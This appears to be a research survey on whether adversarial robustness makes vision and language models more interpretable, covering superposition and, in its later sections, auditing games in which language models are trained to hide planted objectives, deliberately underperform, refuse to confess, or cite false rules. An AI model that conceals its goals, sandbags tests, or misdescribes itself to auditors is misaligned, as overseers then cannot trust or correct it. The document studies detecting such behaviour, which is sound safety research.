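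An effect in one model may not hold in others, so the experiment needs repeating at several sizes. Canale used one training recipe on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured how much compute it took to bring each fault below a fixed target. For false answers, the compute scaled as the model's size to the power −0.05, so a model 100 times larger would need about 20% less. For risky stated dispositions, the exponent was 0.48, so a model 100 times larger would need about nine times as much. The results for sycophancy were too uncertain to classify. Because the recipe was the same at every size, these differences cannot come from developers training their larger models differently, as they could in a comparison of released models.

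## Adversarially robust image models and interpretable features

The claim that robustness helps interpretability comes mainly from work on image classifiers, and it has three steps: adversarial training makes a network stop using fragile features, which tiny pixel changes can reverse; the remaining features resemble what people see in the image; and people can therefore understand the network better. The evidence is strong for the first step, mixed for the second, and thin for the third.

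### Fragile features

Adversarial training minimises a network's error on the worst perturbation of each image within the limit ε. Ordinary training uses only the unaltered images, so it rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that this is why small perturbations fool classifiers so easily. They use "feature" for any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f has mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y·f(x)], the average of y·f(x) over the data, is above zero. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to every image:

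E[ min y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0, with the minimum over all allowed δ.

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It helps on ordinary images, but an attacker can turn it against the classifier.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial example to show why a network would rely on such features. One input matches the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 inputs are almost pure noise, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of only 0.04 in the direction of the label. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it gives the right label more than 99.9% of the time, and a classifier trained for accuracy will use it. But an attacker who shifts each noisy input by 0.08 against the label moves the average to the other side of zero, and the classifier is then almost always wrong. The same shift is too small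 to flip the first input, so an adversarially trained classifier relies on that input and is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain non-robust features by relabelling CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For each training picture, they picked a new class at random, changed the picture very slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. A picture labelled "ship" might still look like a dog to a person. A new classifier trained only on these pictures got 63.3% of ordinary test pictures right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. In a second version, every class had one fixed replacement, so all dogs might be labelled "ship". The new classifier still scored 43.7%, even though anything it learned from the visible animals and vehicles would have lowered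 its score. The slight changes must therefore carry information about the classes.

Ilyas and colleagues also generated training pictures that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust classifier, which is good evidence that adversarial training works by dropping fragile features. However, fragile features don't account for every successful attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the name "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit a blind spot in a particular set of weights and involve no useful feature.

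Dropping predictive features can make a classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on full datasets reduced this accuracy, and a larger ε reduced it further. With little training data, adversarial training improved accuracy, especially for handwritten digits. In their artificial example the loss is unavoidable, since any classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the loss is avoidable on real images because the classes in standard datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. The loss would then be a fault of current training methods.

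### Gradients and reconstructed images

The early evidence for resemblance to human vision consists largely of pictures. Tsipras and colleagues calculated how strongly each pixel affected the network's error and displayed the result as an image, called a saliency map. The maps looked like noise for standard networks but showed the object's edges and outlines for adversarially trained ones, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The researchers then changed images by much more than the ε used in training, always in the direction that raised the error. This produced noisy copies of the originals when they used a standard network, but a robust network often yielded images that a person could take for members of another class.

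*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found the same effect in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and picks the most common label. Adversarial training is therefore not the only way to produce the effect.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, examined the activations in the layer just before an image classifier's output. They adjusted the pixels of one photograph, say of a dog, until its activations matched those of another, say of a bird. With a standard network, the activations could match almost exactly while the picture still looked almost exactly like the dog. With a robust network, the picture came to look like the bird, and this worked even for classes absent from the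 training data. They also searched for images that maximised a single activation. The robust network yielded recognisable patterns, and the same activation gave the same pattern from different starting images, while the standard network mostly yielded patterns without any obvious meaning.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer a mathematical reason for the clearer maps. Take a linear classifier that computes the score ⟨x, z⟩, which multiplies each pixel of x by a weight in z and adds up the results, and that chooses the class by the score's sign. The smallest change that flips the decision has length

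ρ(x) = |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖.

The gradient of the score is z itself, so z is also the saliency map. Etmann and colleagues define the alignment between an image and its saliency map by the same formula as robustness, so the two are equal in this case. For an "image" of two pixels, x = (3, 4), the weights z = (1, 0) give 3 for both. The weights z = (3, 4) give 5, the highest possible value, because the saliency map is then an exact copy of the image.

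Adding a constant to the score breaks the identity. With z = (1, 0) and a constant of −2, the score is 3 − 2 = 1, so a change of length 1 now flips the decision, but the alignment is still 3. A neural network behaves like a linear classifier with a constant only in a small region around each image, and both the weights and the constant vary from region to region. To test how much of the relation still holds, Etmann and colleagues trained networks while penalizing large gradients to different degrees, which also makes networks more robust. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the more robust networks had higher median alignment. On handwritten digits, alignment rose and then levelled off. Within a single ImageNet network, however, there was no visible correlation between alignment and robustness across images, so a clear saliency map for one photograph doesn't indicate that the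 network's decision about it is robust.

### Whether robust networks categorise as people do

The newest vision study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), compares how people and four leading robust classifiers categorize images. The classifiers get 71% to 80% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right, and 42% to 62% under attack. The study used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that each made two of the classifiers disagree, so that one might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. The classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The majority choice of the other participants matched people's choices at least 85% of the time.

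The figure of about 50% is less damning than it looks, because a person agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers on every picture, so the four must average about 50%. But none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the others, although a classifier with human categories could have scored over 85%.

Classifiers that were not used to make the pictures give a fairer comparison. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust models and found that they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The models that best resisted attacks did not match people's answers more closely than the rest.

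The study included no standard classifiers, so it can't show whether adversarial training had moved these models towards human categories. Earlier work that Reznik and colleagues cite suggests that it does. When a robust and a standard classifier disagreed about small, simple images, people tended to agree with the robust one. Robust networks may well be closer to human vision than standard ones but still far from it, because adversarial training only constrains their answers for images very near the training examples. For these models, that meant changing no pixel by more than 4/255 of its range.

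### Three senses of "interpretable"

Researchers call a network interpretable when visualisations of it look sensible, when explanations of it are faithful to its computation, or when people can predict its behaviour. Suppose a classifier recognises ships by the water around them. A saliency map that outlines the ship looks sensible but misrepresents what the classifier is doing, while a map that highlights the water is faithful but may look like a mistake. Someone who understands the classifier can predict that it will fail on a ship in dry dock. The saliency and reconstruction experiments mostly concern how the visualisations look.

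A saliency map can look sensible for reasons that have little to do with the classifier's decision. Alignment measures how much the map resembles the input, and a map that traced the outlines of every image would look reasonable whatever the classifier had decided. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. In images of handwritten digits, the background pixels have the value zero, so anything the map highlights there adds nothing to ⟨x, z⟩. But the blank space on the left of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8. A map that correctly highlighted this space would score lower on alignment, because the highlighting increases ‖z‖. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) suggests another possible reason that maps look sensible. The gradients of robust classifiers resemble the directions that diffusion models, a type of image generator, use to make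 a picture more realistic. The gradients may therefore look natural partly because they reflect what images are like in general.

There is still a good argument that adversarial training helps with faithfulness. If a standard network relies on patterns that people cannot see, an explanation that makes sense to people must leave those patterns out. Methods that only make the explanation look cleaner hide these patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues point out. Adversarial training changes the network instead, which at least makes it possible for an explanation to be both understandable and faithful.

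One way to test whether the explanations are actually more faithful is to delete the pixels they mark as important, retrain the network, and measure how far accuracy falls. *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) used this test on classifiers that combine a feature extractor with a generative model. Versions with shallower extractors were more robust and had more faithful explanations, but were less accurate on ordinary images. Since depth changed all three, this doesn't show that robustness improved the explanations. A robust prediction can also have a fragile explanation. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes attacks that greatly alter the explanation for a network's prediction without changing the prediction.

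### Whether people predict robust networks better

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on prediction. The study compared nine vision models, including standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated one unit of a network and nine that activated it least, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more. Some participants saw real photographs as examples, and others saw synthetic images generated to maximize or minimize the unit's activation.

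With synthetic images, people did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one, and better than on every other model except GoogLeNet, a much older network. With real photographs, they did better still, getting around 80% correct, and most differences between models were not significant. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that none of the design choices they examined, including adversarial training, made units more interpretable overall. Adversarial training and real examples look like substitutes in this experiment, because robustness helped people who had only synthetic images but added little for those who had photographs.

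This comparison covers one pair of networks on an easy version of the task, which used the photographs that activated each unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. They tested the standard ResNet-50 and one other model on this harder version, but not the robust network, so their results don't show whether its advantage would remain.

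Participants can also beat chance on this task when the examples are uninformative. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, apparently by working out what the unit did *not* respond to. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting each model's baseline reverses their order, leaving gains of 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32. The robust ResNet-50 has no such baseline, so part of its advantage could come from participants finding it easier to eliminate wrong answers.

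Colin and colleagues replaced the task with two others, in which people either clicked where a feature would appear in a new image or described it in words. None of their six models was adversarially trained, but two of their results bear on the claim. People were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, the model whose features they were worst at locating in new images, so features can seem clear to people who have misunderstood them. Features were also more interpretable in models that matched people's broad categories, but not in models that matched finer human judgments of similarity. So even if adversarial training makes a network see more as people do, its effect on interpretability may depend on which aspect of human vision the network comes to match.

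### From interpretability to robustness

Several researchers have tested the reverse, whether making a model's gradients more interpretable makes it more robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have gradients that look sensible to people. This made the classifiers significantly more robust, and the gains were larger when the gradients were better aligned with human perception. Adding the same objective to adversarial training also improved its results. These findings show that such gradients help robustness, but to show synergy, the objective would also have to improve adversarial training more than it improves ordinary training. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) trains a network so that its explanations resist attack, and reports that its classifications then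 resist attack as well.

These experiments intervene on gradients and explanations, and the intervention may change more than how clear they are. Etmann and colleagues suggest a penalty that would raise alignment directly. With g for the gradient, it is

λ(‖x‖²‖g‖² − ⟨x, g⟩²).

Training can reduce this penalty by turning g towards the image, which makes the map clearer. It can also shrink g, which makes the network less sensitive to small changes and so more robust, even if the map looks no better. Etmann and colleagues therefore call for careful controls. One would be a network trained to have equally small gradients but not rewarded for aligning them with the image.

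Clear gradients also do not guarantee much robustness. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) describes networks trained against only very small perturbations. Their gradients aligned with human perception and they were nearly as accurate as standard networks, but they were not highly robust. A developer who only wants clearer gradients may thus avoid most of the loss in accuracy.

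Outside vision, the results are mixed. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, compared three models that recognise emotion in music. The one designed to use meaningful musical features was more robust than a black-box model and about as robust as an adversarially trained one, while using less compute. But it was designed differently from the start, so interpretability may not be the reason. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* notes that robust features in non-visual data may not match anything people can perceive, and that adversarial training can then make explanations less faithful. Any account of the link between robustness and interpretability that also covers language models can't depend on human vision. Superposition is one candidate.

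## Superposition as an explanation of the link with robustness

Superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions, could explain the link between robustness and interpretability. The overlap between features makes activations hard to interpret, and it may also let an attacker change one feature by slightly changing many others. Superposition would then cause both problems, and adversarial training could ease both by reducing superposition. Experiments on toy models support most of this account, but results from image classifiers and GPT-2 Small support it only partially.

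### How small changes add up

If a layer's activations h are a sum of feature directions φ with strengths α, and every direction has length 1, a later layer can read feature j by projecting h onto φⱼ, which gives

φⱼ·h = αⱼ + Σ αᵢ(φᵢ·φⱼ), summed over all other features i.

The first term is the feature's own strength, and the sum is interference from the others. Suppose 50 other features each overlap with the target by 0.1, so their directions are about 84° from it rather than 90°. If an attacker raises each of them by 0.02, each adds only 0.002 to the target, but together they add 50 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.1.

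Ordinary inputs rarely cause this much interference, because few features are active at once and positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. If the 50 contributions had random signs, their sum would typically be about 0.014. A network can learn to ignore anything below, say, 0.05, which removes the ordinary interference but doesn't stop the attack.

How much the overlap helps an attacker depends on how the attack is limited. If no feature may change by more than 0.02, the attacker can raise the target by 0.02 directly and by another 0.1 through the overlaps, for a total of six times the direct change. If the limit is instead on the total length of the change, the equivalent limit is about 0.14. Changing only the target then raises it by 0.14, while the best mixture of changes raises it by 0.17. More overlapping features would widen this gap, and an attacker can exploit overlaps again at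 every layer.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this mechanism would explain several known facts. Perturbations look like noise because they slightly change many unrelated features. Making a network more robust lowers its accuracy because a network with less superposition has room for fewer features. Classifiers can learn real classes from perturbed pictures that were deliberately mislabelled, as Ilyas and colleagues found, because the perturbations are combinations of useful features. Other theories can also explain some of these facts, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

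### Whether superposition makes networks fragile

Gorton and Lewis used a toy model whose features they knew in advance. Its input x lists the strengths of 100 features. The model compresses them into 20 hidden units, h = Wx, and is trained to rebuild them as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When most features are inactive on most inputs, they seldom interfere, so the model learns to store more of them. The researchers could therefore control superposition by changing how often features were active.

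They measured it as features per dimension, ‖W‖²/20, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Each stored feature adds about 1 to that sum, so a model that stores 40 features has two per dimension. (The paper's printed formula divides by n, its symbol for the 100 features, but the measure requires the number of hidden units.)

Across 30 models, those with more superposition were more vulnerable to perturbations one tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability dipped, however, where models arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. One weakness of the experiment is that changing how often features are active also changes the inputs under attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the models with more superposition look safer, which would strengthen their result.

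In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) controlled superposition by limiting the number of hidden units. Their toy classifier receives evidence for several classes and has to identify the class with the most. The researchers can recalculate the right answer after any perturbation, so they can tell whether a changed output is an error or a correct response to the new evidence. With as many hidden units as classes, none of the 1,000 attacks tried at each attack size succeeded. With two hidden units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

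Eight classes are also harder to tell apart than two, so the fall in accuracy alone doesn't prove that overlap is responsible. The form of the attacks is better evidence. If w_j and w_k are the directions for the true class and the wrong one, the theory predicts that an attacker should change the evidence for any class c in proportion to

w_c·(w_k − w_j).

If the directions did not overlap, the predicted attack would be zero for every class except j and k. Attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the prediction, where 1 means the same direction and random perturbations scored about 0. Attacks also transferred between models with similar feature arrangements. They worked on a second model 98% of the time when the training data forced both models into nearly the same arrangement, and 5% of the time when the data left the arrangement free.

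These results show that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary, and their tests on image classifiers suggest that other weaknesses also make networks vulnerable. They trained vision transformers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. Widening this layer from two units to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, and ordinary accuracy rose from 58% to 89%. Accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%.

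Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that vulnerability isn't due only to low capacity, since capacity and ordinary accuracy improved while robustness didn't. But removing most of the overlap in the last layer left the classifier almost as easy to fool. The remaining weakness could come from superposition in earlier layers or from something else.

### Whether adversarial training reduces superposition

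When Gorton and Lewis trained their toy models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, the models stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the standard model had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. The robust models also resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, so adversarial training must have done more than reduce the number of features. It may also have arranged the remaining features in a less harmful way.

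Nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. More superposition should make activations harder to rebuild from a fixed number of dictionary entries. The activations of more robust networks were easier to rebuild, whether the autoencoder could use 8, 16 or 32 entries at a time.

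Gorton and Lewis could think of no change other than reduced superposition that would lower this error. But the activations of robust networks might vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped just as much. The ResNet18 experiment also tests only one direction of the claim, because the researchers had no way to reduce superposition in a real network and see whether it became more robust.

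Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure and got a different answer. They fit a sparse autoencoder and calculate each entry's share pᵢ of the total activation across many inputs. The number of effective features is

F = exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

and superposition is F/N, where N is the number of neurons in the layer. Four entries with equal shares give F = 4. If one entry has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6, since the network makes little use of the last three. With two neurons, superposition would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. In toy models with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

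The researchers then adversarially trained several types of image classifier. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, F should have fallen every time. It often fell on tasks with ten classes, by as much as 60%, but it rose on tasks with two classes, up to double the original number. Network size also mattered. Among networks with a single hidden layer, those with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add defensive features, while networks without it have to drop some features.

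Both effects can occur in one network. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of effective features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep layers. The growth in the deep layers disappeared when the network was only a quarter as wide. This may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's result for the same type of network, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave much less spare capacity.

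However, F counts features and doesn't directly measure how much they overlap. A network could add features and still arrange them so that they interfere less. Superposition could then still explain the link with robustness, but a count of features would be a poor test of that explanation. Bereska and colleagues also warn that the count depends on how well the autoencoder was trained, and they treat their findings as exploratory. If the growth in features is real, having fewer features cannot be the general reason that robust image classifiers look clearer. They suggest that such classifiers may instead replace shortcuts with features closer to human concepts.

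### Which features a robust network drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by causing a network to drop its non-robust features. The experiment uses Gorton and Lewis's toy model, with 30 strong features (multiplied by 6) and 70 weak ones (multiplied by 0.2). At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At two of these levels, the standard model dropped none, so the model had enough capacity to represent the weak features, and the attacks caused it to drop them.

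The perfect match is less impressive than it looks, because the set-up nearly guarantees it. At the highest sparsity level, an attack has a length of about 0.9, while an active weak feature has a value of about 0.19, so the attacker can erase or fake the feature. Ignoring a weak feature also adds only 1/900 as much squared error as ignoring a strong one. The weak features are only a stand-in for non-robust ones, because the toy model has no labels to predict. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels from the range in which adversarial training consistently makes the model drop more features. The experiment therefore shows that this explanation can work, but not that it accounts for what happens in real classifiers.

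### A test on GPT-2 Small

A second study, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026), tested whether adversarial training makes a language model easier to decompose. Elimadi is the sole author, and the model, GPT-2 Small, has only 124 million parameters.

Elimadi trained copies of the same released language model on the same billion tokens in the same order, one copy normally and the others adversarially. The attacks changed the vectors that represent the words rather than the words themselves. An attack raised the prediction error by 1.64 in the normally trained copy and by 0.36 in the most robust one.

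The main task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with the right name. Both copies chose the right name more than 99% of the time, so differences in their internals are unlikely to be due to skill. A sparse autoencoder rebuilt the robust model's activations with 2.65% less error. The robust model also used 26% fewer of the autoencoder's features on this task, 1,196 compared with 1,612. Both differences held when Elimadi retrained the autoencoders from different random starts.

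The robust model's activations also varied along fewer directions. Elimadi treats this as independent confirmation that the model's representations are simpler. The finding also supports the alternative reading of the ResNet18 result, because this narrower variation could have lowered the autoencoder's error without any reduction in overlap.

The more direct test concerned circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that can produce a behaviour on its own. Elimadi divided GPT-2 Small into 156 components with 32,491 connections, or edges, between them, and ranked the edges by their estimated effect on the task. The next step was to keep the top k edges as they were and give all the others the values they have when the two names are swapped. If Y is the model's preference for the right name, the circuit's faithfulness is

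F(k) = (Y_circuit − Y_swapped) / (Y_full − Y_swapped).

It is 100% if the circuit restores the full model's preference, and 0% if the circuit does no better than the swapped prompt.

| Edges kept | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 32% | 73% | 87% | 89% | 90% | 91% | 98% |
| Robust model | 20% | 61% | 91% | 97% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

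The robust model needed 1,000 edges to reach 90% faithfulness, while the standard model needed 4,000. For 95%, the robust model needed 2,000 and the standard model 16,000. Both needed the same number for 85%, but for 70% the robust model needed 1,000 and the standard model only 512, so simpler representations did not always come with a smaller circuit.

The ratios make the advantage look larger than the underlying curves do. With 4,000 edges, the two models differ by only two percentage points in faithfulness, and the robust model has fallen back to 92%, probably because some of the added edges work against the right answer. If a circuit has to stay above 95% as edges are added, the robust model needs 8,000 edges, and its eightfold advantage shrinks to twofold. The fourfold advantage at 90% doesn't change when the circuit has to stay above that level.

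The advantage at high faithfulness recurred. All four robust versions that passed Elimadi's checks needed at most 2,000 edges for 90% faithfulness and exactly 2,000 for 95%. In a second pair of models, trained on different text, the robust model needed 1,000 edges for 90% and 2,000 for 95%, while the standard model needed 4,000 and 8,000. The robust model in that pair also needed fewer edges at 70%, so the robust model's disadvantage at 70% in the first pair may be noise. Each curve comes from a single run on 200 prompts, and the four robust versions were all compared with the same standard model. Elimadi did not measure how much the results would vary if the standard model were retrained.

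The experiment meets two requirements for a claim like this, because it changes robustness directly and matches the models on the main task. But it has no control with random perturbations, so training on any kind of noisy input might have had the same effect. It also doesn't show that people would understand the robust model sooner. A circuit of 1,000 edges is only about 3% of the network but is still a lot to explain, and no researcher tried to explain either model's circuit.

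Adversarial training also made the model somewhat less capable. In the Greater-Than task, a prompt gives the year something began, and the model has to put more probability on later years than on earlier ones. The difference between these two probabilities was 0.67 for the standard model and 0.44 for the robust one. The robust model used 36% fewer features here too, but that may only be because it did the task less well.

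### Larger language models

None of these five studies adversarially trained a language model larger than GPT-2 Small. Bereska and colleagues measured effective features in the small model Pythia-70M but did not train it to be robust. Elimadi knew of no earlier comparison like the one on GPT-2. That comparison does not show whether the effect would appear in a model thousands of times larger, or after training against jailbreak prompts rather than altered word vectors.

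Large models probably rely on superposition too. Llama 3 8B, for example, uses 4,096 activations to choose among more than 128,000 tokens. Stevinson and colleagues expect interference to persist at larger scales, because a bigger model has more dimensions but also learns more concepts. If Bereska and colleagues are right, this balance between dimensions and concepts would also determine the effect of adversarial training. A large model with spare capacity might become robust by adding features, which would give auditors more to examine.

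## What interpretability adds to audits of models with planted behaviours

The case for letting auditors look inside a model rests on three premises. The first is that a model may misdescribe itself, either because training taught it to hide a fault or because it has no accurate account of its own behaviour. The second is that its activations still carry the missing information, since something in the network has to produce the behaviour. The third is that an auditor can extract and use that information. Tests on model organisms, whose faults are known, support the first two premises fairly well. Support for the third is weaker, because auditors who are free to prompt a model usually gain little from current interpretability tools, and some tools make their performance worse.

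### Auditing games with human teams

Marks and colleagues introduced auditing games for language models in 2025. They taught a model 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, for example that recipes score higher with chocolate in them, even where chocolate is out of place. The model's hidden objective was to exploit these supposed biases, and further training taught it to conceal this. Teams of auditors then had to identify the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams did so.

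Auditors can therefore find an objective that a model has learned to conceal. But four teams and one model are too few to measure what any single tool contributed, and people who know the answer can't repeat the audit. *Diff Mining* (2026) later looked for words that fine-tuning had made more likely in an open copy of the model. The resulting list included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", and it pointed to at least a third of the 52 claims. The method requires a version of the model from before the fine-tuning, which an outside auditor may not have.

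A second game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), was harder. Auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests, and black-box access was not enough. They did not try sparse autoencoders, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, the researchers applied ready-made autoencoders to two of the models, already knowing that both deliberately underperformed. They found features that an auditor might have taken as weak evidence of deliberate errors, but they still disagree about how useful the autoencoders would have been. Recognising such features is far easier for someone who knows the answer than for an auditor who has to pick them out of thousands.

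### An AI auditor with different tools

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat each audit many times. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. They planted each behaviour by training either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with as many ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They also taught each model not to confess, either by training it on evasive answers alone or by penalising confessions as well. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

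The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the model and set the model's instructions, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to make ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model in each configuration.

The first premise held, since the training made confessions much rarer. However, a model can keep flattering people while denying it. One planted behaviour was withholding information from users who might harm animals, and the agent identified it in 60 of 64 audits using only chat.

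| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, operated by the agent alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

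The three best tools are all black-box. Text completion makes the model continue raw text outside the chat format, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces its answer to begin with chosen words. These tools helped only when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent received all the results.

The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which translates intermediate activations into likely next words) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Their usefulness depended on how the target had learned its behaviour. On models trained on documents and evasive answers, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and evasive answers, the rate stayed at about 34%. Where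 the training had also penalised confessions, the tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on average.

The 46.9% is an average across five white-box tools whose results varied widely. Honesty steering did 11 points worse than chat alone on those models, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and a steering vector derived from confessions were the strongest. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model.

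The best black-box result, text completion's overall success rate of 58.0%, should also be discounted because it comes mostly from models trained on documents. Text completion succeeded in about 85% of audits of those models, perhaps because a model that continues raw text may reproduce the documents themselves. The overall rate implies that it succeeded in only about 31% of audits of models trained on conversations. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

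The comparison also slightly favoured the black-box tools. The best of them could generate a hundred new prompts based on a hint from the agent, while the autoencoder, logit-lens and oracle tools only returned readings from the same 50 generic prompts. An agent that suspected a bias about regulation therefore could not check which features were active in a conversation about regulation. The autoencoder was also built for the ordinary Llama model, so it may have lacked features created by planting the behaviours.

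### Why evidence does not always help the auditor

In one case a sparse autoencoder clearly helped. Models with the "Anti-AI Regulation" behaviour are sceptical of AI rules when a conversation turns to specific legislation. On one such model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder's features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent did even better with activation oracles (14 of 16) and with two of the black-box tools (15 of 16).

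In another case, agents had useful evidence but failed to act on it. The model they were auditing hardcodes answers to programming tests that it cannot pass honestly. The autoencoder returned a relevant feature, for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". It arises partly because recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than thinking of the behaviour in the first place. A tool's output can therefore score well with a judge who knows the behaviour and still not help an agent that doesn't.

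Agents also neglected useful tools and relied too much on poor ones. The agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. Honesty steering often produced confessions to faults the models did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. Agents that read the Petri summaries sent about a third as many test prompts of their own as agents with chat alone, and they missed behaviours that chat would have revealed.

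A made-up example shows how quickly these losses add up. Suppose an agent using chat alone succeeds in 35% of audits. A new tool produces good evidence in 60% of the remaining cases, and the agent uses that evidence correctly half the time, which adds 65 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 19.5 points. If the tool also distracts the agent from 30% of what it would have found through chat, that subtracts 10.5 points. The net gain is only 9 points, even though the tool would look excellent in a test of its output alone.

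None of this is unique to interpretability, since agents misread black-box evidence too. A stronger auditor might close some of the gap, because Haiku 4.5 is far from the most capable model available.

### What a tool adds when the model explains itself

In AuditBench, the agent could ask the model almost anything, so it might have learned as much by asking better questions as it did from the white-box tools. Zhong and colleagues built Pando to control for this confounder by varying how well a model explains itself.

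Researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to answer a yes-or-no question from ten fields of information. Each copy learned its own randomly generated decision tree, which used between one and four of the fields. For example, a model might report a policy violation only if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. A third of the models learned to give the true reason after their answer, a third learned to give only the answer, and the rest learned to cite a false rule about entirely different fields.

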